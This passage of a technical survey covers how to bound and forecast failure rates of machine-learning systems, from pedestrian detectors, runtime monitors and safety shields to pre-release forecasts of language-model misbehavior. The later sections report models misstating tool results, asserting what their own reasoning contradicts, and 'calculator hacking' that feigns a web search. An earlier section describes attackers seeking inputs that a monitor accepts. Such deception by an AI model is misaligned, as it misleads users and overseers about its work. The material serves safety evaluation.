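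Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, built a system that checks medical summaries written by a language model and highlights source sentences that the summary may have wrongly left out. Its threshold is set to keep the average share of important omissions that it fails to highlight below 15%, with 95% confidence. They calibrated thresholds on five collections of documents and applied each one to the other four. The share stayed within 15% in 19 of the 20 transfers and reached 15.5% in the other, where they applied a threshold from discharge summaries to summaries of hospital stays.

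The formal guarantee does not cover these transfers. Bedi and colleagues attribute the good result to slack, since the thresholds missed only about 2% to 10% of omissions on the collections they were calibrated on. This slack gives reviewers more to read. On the three collections with the longest documents, the system highlighted 62% to 72% of all source sentences. A separate control for unsupported statements in the summary had less slack. When the researchers calibrated it on short discharge records and applied it to long ones, which offer more opportunities for error, 17.5% of documents contained an unsupported sentence that it had not flagged, above the 15% limit.

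GPT-5, another language model, labeled the data in these experiments. When two clinicians labeled 15 of the doctor–patient conversations, the share of missed omissions was 3.3% by GPT-5's labels, 6.7% by one clinician's and 21.0% by the other's, though these figures are rough because the sample is so small. Replacing GPT-5's labels with a clinician's has the same effect as a conditional shift, since the inputs stay the same and the correct answers change.

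### Monitors at the edge of the envelope

If an engineer can't bound the shift, a monitor might at least detect inputs that the guarantee does not cover. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of monitor in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* and build one of each for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft.

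An operating-domain monitor checks whether a system is within its declared envelope. One such monitor compares an aircraft's position and angles with fixed ranges, such as a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles. Because it follows explicit rules, engineers can verify it by conventional methods. The envelope also requires clear daylight without fog, but the monitor can't check this because the data contained no record of the weather. Only 64% of the 12,212 images in the standard training set fell within the permitted positions.

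An *out-of-distribution* monitor detects inputs unlike the training data. One such monitor measures an image's brightness, saturation, amount of edges and variety of pixel values, and rejects the image if any of these is extreme. If the four checks are independent and each rejects the most extreme 1% of normal images, the monitor rejects about 4% of normal images in total. It could react to fog, but it would accept an ordinary-looking image with an unfamiliar object on the runway.

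The third monitor is meant to predict when the network will be wrong. It records the range of the network's internal values during correct detections and rejects any image that produces values outside that range. This is closer to what a user needs than a test for unfamiliar images, because a network may handle an unfamiliar image well and fail on a familiar one.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) argues that monitors that rely on a classifier's confidence or internal features have a basic weakness. A classifier trained on cats and dogs learns what separates cats from dogs. If an airplane shares a feature that distinguishes dogs, the classifier can label it a dog with high confidence. The classifier can also be uncertain about a familiar photograph because it shows two objects.

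Li and colleagues tested 14 networks with confidence-based monitors set to accept 95% of familiar images. On average, the monitors also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images. For a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks, a monitor based on internal features did barely better than chance at telling dogs from familiar images. Detection improved only slowly as networks got larger. Training with an extra "anything else" class worked only when its examples resembled the unfamiliar objects that appeared later, which is hard to ensure for a car.

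Suppose the pedestrian detector had a monitor of this quality, which catches 40% of the new skateboard riders and rejects 5% of everyone else. Dario and colleagues judge a monitor by the failures it prevents, the failures it lets through and the correct results it rejects. For the fleet that meets 100,000 pedestrians a day, the monitor would prevent about 20 of the 60 daily misses and reject about 5,000 correct results. It would let through about 40 misses, which is still four times the tested rate.

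A monitor also needs a fallback for the cases it rejects. In *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu (2026) added a separate recovery program, trained on human demonstrations, to a robot learning to insert a USB plug. A safety network estimates the risk of each action and how much evidence supports that estimate. The recovery program takes over if the risk is high or little evidence supports the estimate. Across their experiments, unsafe events fell by 13.4% to 57.1% compared with earlier methods that also used a recovery program. Shithil and Liu make no formal guarantee because both the safety network and the recovery program learned from limited data.

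### Inputs chosen by an opponent

An opponent who has seen the system can choose the input distribution P. If the opponent picks only inputs on which the system fails, a failure rate of 0.0001 in the test becomes a rate of 1. The density ratio is then 10,000 and the total variation distance is 0.9999, so any assumption loose enough to include this opponent gives a useless bound.

Even an opponent who knows nothing about the system can exploit a low failure rate by trying random inputs. At a failure rate of 0.0001, the first failure takes 10,000 tries on average, or 100 seconds at 100 tries a second. If the system failed a tenth as often, it would take about 17 minutes. Limiting the number of tries gives some protection against random guessing, but an opponent who can study the network can search for a failure directly and needs far fewer tries.

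Monitors are a weak defense against malicious changes to an image that are too small for people to see. Dario and colleagues class images with such changes as errors within the familiar distribution. Checking the aircraft's position or the image's brightness would not reveal the changes. The monitor of the network's internal values might detect them, but an attacker who has a copy of that monitor can search for an image that the network gets wrong and the monitor accepts.

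A guarantee against an opponent has to assume a limit on what the opponent can change, as randomized smoothing does for small changes to an image. The same idea works for conformal prediction. If no permitted change can move a score by more than 0.1, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 preserves the coverage, but the method must then list every label with a confidence of at least 0.1 instead of 0.2. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies this principle to a problem with no opponent. When a group of robots updates its safety margins, the robots move differently, which changes the data the guarantee covered. The method therefore allows for the update's effect on future scores.

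People can have a similar effect without meaning harm. Applicants who learn that a bank's model favors long employment may delay changing jobs, and some will become better risks while others will only look better. *Model Transferability With Responsive Decision Subjects* (2021) proves that when such responses change how common each outcome is, any model must have at least a certain amount of error on either the original population or the one that has responded to it, and that this minimum grows with the size of the change. If the bank retrains its model on the new applicants, the next applicants can respond to the retrained model, so its calibration data will again come from people who had not seen it.

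## Can component error rates be combined into a system failure rate?

A bound on a pedestrian detector's miss rate covers only one part of a self-driving car. The car must also track the pedestrian, plan a path and apply the brakes, and the public cares how often it hits someone. Engineers can rarely test a whole car long enough to bound that rate directly, so they would like to calculate it from the error rates of the parts.

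### Adding and multiplying

When a system needs all of its components, its failure rate is at most the sum of theirs:

P(A or B or C fails) ≤ P(A fails) + P(B fails) + P(C fails).

By the *union bound*, a system's failure rate is at most the sum of its components' failure rates. Suppose that in encounters with pedestrians a car's detector fails 1 time in 10,000, its planner 2 times in 10,000 and its brakes 1 time in 100,000. The car then fails in at most 3.1 encounters out of 10,000, whether or not the failures tend to coincide. This assumes that the engineers measured each component on the kind of input it receives from the others, and that the car is safe whenever every component works. If each of the three rates is an upper bound with 95% confidence, the 5% chances of error also add up, so all three bounds hold together with at least 85% confidence.

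Redundant components promise much more. If the car misses a pedestrian only when its camera and its radar both do, and each misses 1 in 1,000, multiplying the rates gives 1 in a million. But the general rule is

P(both miss) = P(camera misses) · P(radar misses, given that the camera does),

and the second factor equals the radar's ordinary miss rate only if the two fail independently. If the radar misses 1 in 10 of the pedestrians whom the camera misses, the joint rate is 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the product. Without any knowledge of the dependence, an engineer can only say that the joint rate is no higher than the lower of the two rates, which is 1 in 1,000.

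### Programs that fail together

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Working alone, 27 students at two universities, in Virginia and California, each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor at a missile, and each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

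The programs were individually very good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs. Their individual failure rates would predict about 126 such inputs if failures were independent. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from California failed on all of them. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably never have failed on the same input.

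The effect of majority voting can be calculated from the published counts. The average program failed on about 700 inputs per million. Three randomly chosen programs would have lacked a correct majority on about 37 per million, so voting would have reduced failures by a factor of 19. If the programs had failed independently, the expected rate would have been about 1 per million, a reduction by a factor of more than 600.

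About half of the 45 faults affected two or more programs. For example, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one student forgot that the angle they form can be 180 degrees as well as zero. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They limit their conclusion to this one problem, and the programs were at most 1,004 lines long. They conclude that the benefit of voting can be much smaller than the product rule predicts, not that voting is useless.

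The experiment is relevant again because language models write programs cheaply. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people have started to generate many versions from one specification. If one model writes all the versions, they may share even more mistakes than the 27 students' programs did. Two neural networks trained on the same photographs may likewise both fail on whatever those photographs lack. Engineers also can't assume independence where they can't measure it. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, judge the subjective arguments for independence too weak to make it an axiom.

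### Misses that last

Successive frames from one camera are also a kind of redundancy. Suppose a car can still brake in time after missing a pedestrian in four frames in a row, but not after five, and the detector misses 1% of frames. If frames are independent, the probability of missing a given five in a row is

0.01⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰.

If instead each miss has a 0.8 probability of leading to another, it is

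0.01 · 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.004,

which is about 40 million times as high. At 30 frames a second, about 7% of three-second approaches would contain such a run of misses. The miss rate per frame is 1% in both cases, so an engineer also has to measure how long misses last. Like the gaps in Ramesh and Haralick's boundaries, they tend to last because neighboring samples share a cause, such as a dark coat or a low sun.

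Pai's sign detector, which combines 12 images of each sign, has the same weakness. If 1 sign in 1,000 is so dirty that the network never finds it, the component will fail in at least 10 out of 10,000 taxi operations, which is above the limit of 2.

### When errors change the next input

A moving system adds another complication, because its errors affect what it will see next. An aircraft that misjudges its position on a taxiway steers the wrong way, and its camera then sees the center line from an unusual angle. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, studied an experimental Boeing system of this kind. A neural network called TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the center line and its heading, and a controller steers accordingly. They grouped the positions into five zones and tested the network on 11,108 images:

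| True position | Images | Correct zone | Mistaken for center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far left | 398 | 25% | 38% |
| Left | 2,693 | 37% | 63% |
| Center | 4,084 | 84% | – |
| Right | 3,304 | 66% | 34% |
| Far right | 629 | 36% | 24% |

The network's overall accuracy of 62% is specific to this mix of test images. The network identifies the correct zone 84% of the time when the aircraft is in the center, but only 25% of the time when the aircraft is at the far left and most needs a correction. How often the aircraft is in each zone depends on the network's earlier errors, so no fixed set of test images can have the right mix for every controller.

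Engineers can avoid this problem by measuring error rates separately for each true state and using a model of the aircraft to calculate how often each state occurs.

### From a confusion matrix to a system

A *confusion matrix* is a table of how often a classifier reports each label for each true class. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, give an algorithm that turns one into a model of the whole system:

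1. Divide the system's possible situations into a finite number of states.
2. For each true state, take the probability of each reading from the confusion matrix.
3. For each reading, look up what the controller does and which state follows.
4. Add up the probabilities of all readings that lead from state s to state s′. The sum is the probability of moving from s to s′.

The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one. A program called a model checker then calculates the probability that the chain ever violates a safety rule, such as "the aircraft never leaves the taxiway."

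Păsăreanu and colleagues did this for the taxiing aircraft, using a model with five positions, three headings and three actions (left, right and straight on). They published every probability, so a short path can be calculated by hand. Suppose the aircraft is on the center line and pointing straight ahead. The network misclassifies the heading as left in 30% of such images. Across all possible readings, the probability that the controller makes a needless right turn is 27%. The aircraft is then to the right of the line and pointing right, and the probability of a second right turn is 3.7%. In the model, that turn takes the heading past its limit of 35 degrees. The probability of this two-decision path is 0.27 × 0.037, or about 1%.

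The model checker took less than a tenth of a second for 30 steps. Badithela and colleagues note that such programs have handled Markov chains with billions of states. The size of the neural network doesn't matter, because the method uses only its outputs.

The calculated probability is exact for the model, but the model assumes that the test images represent the taxiway and that the distribution of images doesn't change. It also assumes that each reading is independent of earlier mistakes in the same state. If a shadow makes the network report "pointing left" in several images in a row, the probability of the second right turn could be far higher than 3.7%.

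Lasting errors don't always make things worse, though. In the example of Badithela and colleagues, a car starts at a speed of 10 cells per step and must stop exactly at a crosswalk 55 cells ahead if a pedestrian is waiting. At each step the detector reports a pedestrian with probability 10/15, another object with probability 2/15 and an empty sidewalk with probability 3/15. The car slows down for objects too, so it stops in the right place if it sees either a pedestrian or an object nine times and then a pedestrian:

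(12/15)⁹ · 10/15 ≈ 0.09.

(The paper prints 0.895, which has a misplaced decimal point.) If the detector instead kept its first answer throughout, the car would stop correctly whenever that answer was right, which is 67% of the time. Lasting errors raise the success rate here because the car needs ten correct readings in a row, but they lower it when one correct reading out of five is enough. An engineer therefore can't tell from the detector alone whether assuming independent errors is cautious.

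The confusion matrix should also count the errors that affect what the controller does. If five pedestrians are waiting and the detector finds four, the car will still stop. In *Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis*, Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2023) therefore count whether the detector detected any pedestrian, using a separate matrix for each range of distances. On a public set of street images, this gave less pessimistic results than an ordinary confusion matrix. They still assumed that the surroundings don't move and that the car locates objects perfectly.

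### Putting intervals around the probabilities

The entries of a confusion matrix are point estimates, so the failure rate calculated from them may be too low. Păsăreanu and colleagues also computed confidence intervals for the system's failure probability, but this slowed the calculation so much that it did not finish within two hours for horizon settings above 4.

They also left out any mistake that never occurred in the data. For example, the network never reported "right" for any of the 398 images from the far left. By the formula for tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the rate of that mistake is still about 0.75%. The mistake would also be one of the most dangerous, because the controller would respond by steering left, off the taxiway.

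In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025), Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues replace each probability with an interval. In their example, a car approaches an obstacle, and the detector's success rate depends on the distance between them. They divide the distance into bins and compute a confidence interval for the success rate in each bin. They use the union bound to set the confidence level, so with ten bins, 95% confidence overall requires 99.5% confidence for each interval.

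Each interval covers only the average success rate in its bin. Their simulated detector finds the obstacle 62% of the time at 30 meters and 38% of the time at 40 meters, so it does worse than the bin's average at the far end. They therefore widen each interval by the change across the bin, estimated by fitting a smooth S-shaped curve to the data. The calculated range for the car's safety then contains the true value with the chosen confidence, provided the curve captures the change within every bin. In the simulated test, the widened intervals contained the true value for every bin width, but the unwidened ones did so only for very narrow bins. However, the simulated detector followed exactly the kind of curve they fitted, so the test doesn't show what happens when the curve is wrong.

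### A shield that allows for uncertain perception

A *shield* is a program that blocks unsafe actions while the system is running. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) presents one that accounts for both perception errors and limited data about them. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a model of a system whose controller can't see the true state and must infer it from imperfect readings. In an interval POMDP, the probability of each reading is known only to within a range.

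The method starts with a list of actions that are safe in each true state, which engineers can derive from the known dynamics. It then uses labeled data to compute a confidence interval for the probability of each reading in each state. While the system runs, the shield tracks every *belief* (an assignment of probabilities to the possible states) that is consistent with the readings so far and with some choice of probabilities from the intervals. It permits an action only if the action is safe with probability at least β under every one of these beliefs.

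In their two-state example, the shield initially gives state 1 a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. It then receives a reading that occurs with probability 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2. The lowest probability of state 1 that fits is

0.4 · 0.7 / (0.4 · 0.7 + 0.6 · 0.4) ≈ 0.54,

and the highest is about 0.87. With β = 0.6, the shield blocks an action that is safe only in state 1. A shield that used the middle of each range would calculate 0.73 and allow it.

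The guarantee has two levels of probability. With a chosen confidence in the data, the system stays safe for H steps with a probability of at least

(β · γ)ᴴ,

where γ is the probability that an action on the safe list keeps the system safe for one step. In all four test systems γ was 1. Even so, β = 0.95 guarantees only a 36% chance of staying safe for 20 steps. A guarantee of 99% would need β = 0.9995, and the highest value that Scarbro and Mangal tested was 0.95. The guarantee also assumes that the shield always has an action to permit.

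The shield often blocked every action, leaving the system stuck. In simulations of the taxiing aircraft over 20 steps, 25.5% of runs failed and another 21.5% got stuck. With a simpler shield that ignored the uncertainty in the error rates, 35.5% failed and 15.5% got stuck. In a grid world with obstacles, the new shield let 6% of runs fail, compared with 16% for the simpler one, but 80% of runs got stuck instead of 52%. A vehicle on the ground can usually stop safely when its shield blocks every action, but an aircraft in flight can't.

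The computation also limits the method to small systems. The four test systems had 16, 50, 82 and 344 states, and the version with the guarantee was practical only for the two smallest. A faster version, which samples beliefs instead of covering them all, ran on all four but has no guarantee.

The shield uses a separate error-rate interval for each true state, so its guarantee still holds when a new controller visits the states in different proportions. The guarantee no longer holds if new weather pushes the error rates outside the intervals, and it can also fail if errors persist from one frame to the next. For example, a detector that misses 1% of frames might get an interval of 0.5% to 2%, but if its miss rate right after a miss is 80%, the shield will give far too much weight to the second reading.

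### Contracts between perception and control

A *perception contract* replaces error probabilities with a limit on the errors themselves. For each true state x, the contract names a set M(x) of acceptable readings. It has to meet two conditions:

- Conformance: in every permitted environment, the perception system's reading in state x lies in M(x).
- Correctness: whichever reading in M(x) the controller receives, its action keeps the system in a safe region.

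For example, the contract for a lane-keeping car might allow the estimated position to be off by up to 30 centimeters. Vision engineers then have to show that the error never exceeds 30 centimeters, and control engineers have to show that the car stays in its lane despite such errors. If both succeed, the car is certain to stay in its lane, no matter how long the errors last or how they depend on each other.

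*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) uses contracts to correct readings while a car is driving. The car doesn't know its true state, so the method inverts the contract to find which states could have produced the reading. The controller then acts as if the riskiest of these were true. If a reading of 20 meters to the car ahead could come from any distance between 14 and 23 meters, the controller brakes as if the distance were 14 meters. This is safe only if an action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one. Hard braking for a car ahead may violate that condition if another car is close behind.

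The test used a driving simulator and two neural networks that find the lane and the car ahead. Its 54 scenarios combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. All 54 were safe with perfect perception, but only the 9 in clear weather were safe with the networks. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe, and the trips took only 2.8% longer on average.

Miao and colleagues trace the 12 remaining failures to states outside the set that the correction treated as possible. They had trained another neural network on 5,000 examples to predict that set, but it contained the true state for only 91.2% of the test data, and the theorem requires 100%. The union bound could give a weaker guarantee without assuming that readings are independent. But with 8.8% of readings in violation, the bound on the probability of any violation exceeds 100% after 12 readings. To keep that bound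 below 1% over 100 readings, the violation rate would have to be below 1 in 10,000.

The results also varied by controller. The correction rescued all 15 unsafe scenarios with one controller, 12 with another and 6 with the third, although all three used the same vision networks and trained set. The controllers may have steered the car into different situations, or some may tolerate violations better. No one could have predicted from the 91.2% alone which cars would stay safe.

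The system was moderately sized, with seven state variables and three readings. Unlike the shield, the correction has to consider only the states that fit the current reading, so a large total number of states is less of an obstacle. Conformance is harder to prove because it must hold for every image in every permitted environment.

### When one network does everything

Miao and colleagues state that their method is for systems that first interpret sensor data and then choose an action. An *end-to-end* network goes straight from camera images to steering and braking. It may never compute the distance to the car ahead, so the engineer may have no estimate to compare with the true distance and no separate controller to prove correct. The two conditions of a perception contract then merge into the claim the engineer wanted to break into parts, that the network always chooses a safe action.

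An engineer can still combine errors over time. The Markov chain for the taxiing aircraft needs only the probability of each action in each state, whether one program or two produce the action. There are 15 combinations of position and heading, and three actions, so the engineer would estimate 45 probabilities from images and give them to the model checker. However, a new version of the network would require estimating all 45 again, whereas with separate parts, an engineer can change the controller and keep the confusion matrix.

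This approach works for a taxiway because a few numbers are enough to describe the situation. If a street scene had ten relevant quantities with ten possible values each, there would be 10 billion states, and nearly all of them would have no test images. A network that also uses earlier frames makes the problem harder, because its action depends on more than the current state.

The engineer could also add a separate emergency brake and return to the rule for redundant components. Suppose the network gets into a dangerous situation on 1 trip in 100,000, and the brake is designed to fail in at most 1 of 100 such situations. The combined rate would be at most 1 in 10 million. But the brake's rate has to hold in the situations that the network gets wrong, which may be hard for the brake too. Showing that it does with 95% confidence takes about 300 of these situations without a brake failure.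 Collecting them takes about 30 million trips, as many as it would take to test the network and the brake together for a rate of 1 in 10 million.

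## Can the misbehavior rates of language models be predicted before release?

Developers estimate how often a language model misbehaves by running it on a sample of queries and counting the failures. They sample because a language model, like an end-to-end driving network, has no separate parts whose error rates an engineer could combine. Its inputs are also whatever people type, so no short list of states describes its situation.

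Failures are harder to count for a language model than for a pedestrian detector, because few queries have a single correct answer. The tester instead describes a failure in words, such as "claims to have completed a task without doing so." A million answers are too many for people to read, so a second language model, the *judge*, labels the ones that fit the description.

The answers are also partly random, so each query has its own failure probability. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next word. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of the requests. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1% to 27%.

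A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 can mean that one query in 10,000 always fails, or that every query fails on average once in 10,000 attempts. In the first case, a developer who finds a bad query can block it. In the second, blocking particular queries doesn't help, and a user who repeats any query 10,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one failure.

Published figures don't always show which rate they describe. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's report on Claude 2. The model gave a harmful answer to 4 of 328 prompts, but the testers had sampled five answers to each prompt. Between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 answers could have been harmful, so the rate per answer was between 0.2% and 1.2%.

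### Replaying old conversations

The most direct way to get representative queries is to reuse real ones. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI picks random user messages from recent conversations with the old model, keeps each conversation up to that point and has the new model write the next reply. A judge labels the replies, and the share with a given kind of misbehavior is the forecast for the new model. After release, the same judge labels a sample of real replies to check the forecast.

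The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of three earlier models. It excluded business customers, coding agents, API traffic and conversations with attached files, so its forecasts don't cover them.

For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehavior. They registered a first set of forecasts before the release in March 2026, then improved the simulation and registered a second set on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The second set was therefore blind to the results, although the team made it after the release. These are some of the final figures, per 100,000 replies:

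| Behavior | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Previous model's rate | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstates or invents tool results | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Presents as true what its own reasoning says is not | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Hateful content | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |
| Extremist content | 1.3 | 0.9 | 4.6 |

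(In *calculator hacking*, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for the answer.)

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast across the GPT-5 releases was off by a factor of 1.5. If the actual rate is 10 per 100,000, that means a forecast of 15 or about 7. This is accurate enough for many decisions, but five of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were off by more than a factor of two, and all five erred in the dangerous direction by being too low.

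The forecast for calculator hacking was the worst, at 21 times too low. Chance can't explain this. If the simulation contained about 200,000 replies, the forecast was based on about three cases, and the 95% upper bound would have been about 3.9 per 100,000. The actual rate was nine times that bound, which accounts for sampling error but not for differences between the simulation and real use.

OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviors that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. If a behavior occurs at that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages has a 37% chance of containing no cases of it. The zero-failure formula would then give an upper bound on the rate of about 1 in 67,000.

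### Did the simulation beat simpler forecasts?

Williams and colleagues compared their simulation's forecasts with two simpler ones, one of which assumes that each behavior will be as common as it was with the previous model. The simulation was closer than that forecast for 11 of the 20 behaviors, but its average score was slightly worse, so the registered test did not support the claim that the simulation is better (p = 0.66).

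The simulation was closer than a forecast of no change for 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, and for 3 of the other 9. But a developer doesn't know before release which rates will change, and looking only at those that did puts the no-change forecast at a disadvantage.

The other comparison used OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The team converted failure rates on these prompts into forecasts by fitting a curve to past releases. The simulation was closer for 6 of the 9 behaviors that the prompts cover (p = 0.047). The researchers don't call this a confirmation, because they corrected an error in the prompt-based forecasts after seeing the outcomes. The correction made those forecasts stronger and raised the p-value from 0.006 to 0.047.

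Challenging prompts can also miss a change completely. In the extremism category, all four models had a failure rate of zero on the challenging prompts, while the rate in real use went from 0.1 to 2.0 to 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000. Across the three changes of model, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16. In the 13 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was right in 12 and the challenging prompts in 7.

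The team also searched for kinds of misbehavior that nobody had listed. An automated search of simulated GPT-5.1 replies would have found calculator hacking before that model's release. For GPT-5.4, a search of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kinds. The researchers conclude that no new kind occurred in more than about 1 in 35,000 conversations, because at that rate it would have appeared about 20 times. This assumes the search never misses a behavior that appears at least ten times. The only evidence of the search's sensitivity is that it found calculator hacking, which was fairly common.

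### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because people use the new model differently or because the simulation is unrealistic. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own real conversations. The model and the conversations were the same as in real use, so apart from chance, any difference in the misbehavior rate came from the simulation. They measured the effect of using older conversations by comparing this result with the one from the simulation based on GPT-5.2's conversations.

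The simulation caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the main cause was the software that generated the replies, which differed from the software used in production. They have since replaced the reply software.

This result is encouraging because engineers can fix such software. But the factor of 2.5 comes from one change between two similar models, and it could be larger for the next change. If a model has a new tool, users may make requests that no old conversation contains. The rate of the typical behavior also varied more from week to week within a release than from one release to the next, although changes to the models' standing instructions may explain part of this.

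Agents are harder to simulate because they act on files, websites and other programs. A tester can't let an unreleased model repeat its predecessor's work on live systems, since it might do the damage that the test is meant to predict. The team had another language model generate the tools' responses instead. To make these realistic, they gave it the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services.

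The team tested the simulator on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A program based on GPT-5.4 compared a real and a simulated continuation of each session and had to pick the real one. It chose wrongly 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-5.4 also misbehaved about as often in simulated sessions as in real ones. This is good evidence that the simulator works for a model whose real sessions it can consult, but weaker evidence that it works for a new model, because the original session helps less when the new model acts differently. The team published forecasts for GPT-5.5 from these sessions, but no comparison with the model's later behavior.

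Outsiders can't use OpenAI's private conversations, so the team also tried WildChat, a collection of 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. That is surprisingly good for such old data and suggests that an outside auditor could make rough forecasts for chat, but it doesn't show that the same would work for agents.

### Extrapolating from the worst queries

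Developers also want to know about failures too rare to appear in any test. A query that has never produced a failure may still have a measurable probability of producing one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the highest measured probabilities to forecast still higher ones.

Let Q(n) be the failure probability that only one query in n exceeds. For each test query with failure probability p, the researchers compute a score,

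ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that the logarithm of the share of queries above a high score often falls along a straight line:

ln(1/n) = a·ψ + b.

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line. Converted back into probabilities, it becomes

−ln Q(n) = C · n^(−k),

where C and k are positive constants that follow from a and b.

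Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one in 100 has a failure probability above 0.01% and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.1%. If Q is the failure probability that one query in n exceeds, then −ln Q falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9, as n rises from 100 to 1,000. If it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in n, one query in 10,000 will have a failure probability above 0.6%, and one in 100,000 will have one above 2%.

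In the main experiments, Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries, an extrapolation of up to about three orders of magnitude. The queries asked for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by far more. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores.

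The researchers also forecast how many queries would have a failure probability above a high threshold when no test query did. The typical error was a factor of six or seven, compared with at least 2,000 for the simpler method. The forecasts are therefore useful for deciding where to look for problems, but they are not upper bounds, because the method gives no confidence limits and depends on only ten queries. In most experiments, "failure" also meant producing one fixed sentence or keyword rather than any harmful answer, because the probability of a fixed output takes little computation.

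The extrapolation assumes that the worst queries in deployment are more extreme versions of the worst ones in the test. Suppose one query in 50,000 contains an odd combination of symbols that always makes the model fail. A test of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of containing none of these, and the scores of the other queries wouldn't reveal them. The test and deployment queries also came from the same source, so the results don't show what happens when users change their behavior or attackers adapt.

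### Sampling from an unsafe copy

Measuring a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 for a single query normally takes tens of thousands of answers. Angell and colleagues reduce this number with importance sampling. They leave the queries unchanged and sample answers from an altered copy of the model that misbehaves more often, whereas a tester of self-driving cars would make dangerous situations more common.

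To make the copy, they record the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless examples, then subtract the harmless average from the harmful one. Adding this difference to the model's activity while it writes makes harmful answers more likely. As in the simulated road tests, they then reweight each harmful answer using its probabilities under the original model and the copy.

In the experiments, the method needed about 5% of the usual number of samples, so 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000. The estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. But as with simulated traffic, the method can miss a failure that the copy doesn't make more common, such as a rare kind of dangerous advice.

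Estimates that need less compute also made it possible to test how much wording matters. A language model rewrote each request in 25 ways that were not designed to trick the models. Phi-4's probability of giving a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobia was about 1 in a million, but for one of the rewrites it was 19%. A failure probability measured for one wording is therefore a poor predictor of the probability for other wordings of the same request.

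Angell and colleagues then accurately predicted the highest failure probabilities among 70% of the rewritten requests using the other 30%. But they divided the rewrites at random, so almost every request had versions in both groups. The result shows that the method can predict the effect of new wordings, which is easier than predicting the effect of new requests. The method also needs access to the model's internal numbers, and the experiments covered only small models that answer a single message without first reasoning in writing.

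### When the judge is wrong

All these methods count what the judge flags. If π is the true failure rate, m the judge's misdetection rate and f its false alarm rate, the measured rate is

π · (1 − m) + (1 − π) · f.

Suppose a model misbehaves once in 100,000 answers, and the judge misses 10% of failures and wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless answers. Per 100,000 answers, the judge would then flag an average of 0.9 real failures and 10 harmless answers, so the measured rate would be 10.9 per 100,000, about 11 times the true rate. If the developer halved the true rate, the measured rate would fall only to about 10.4, a change that few tests could detect.

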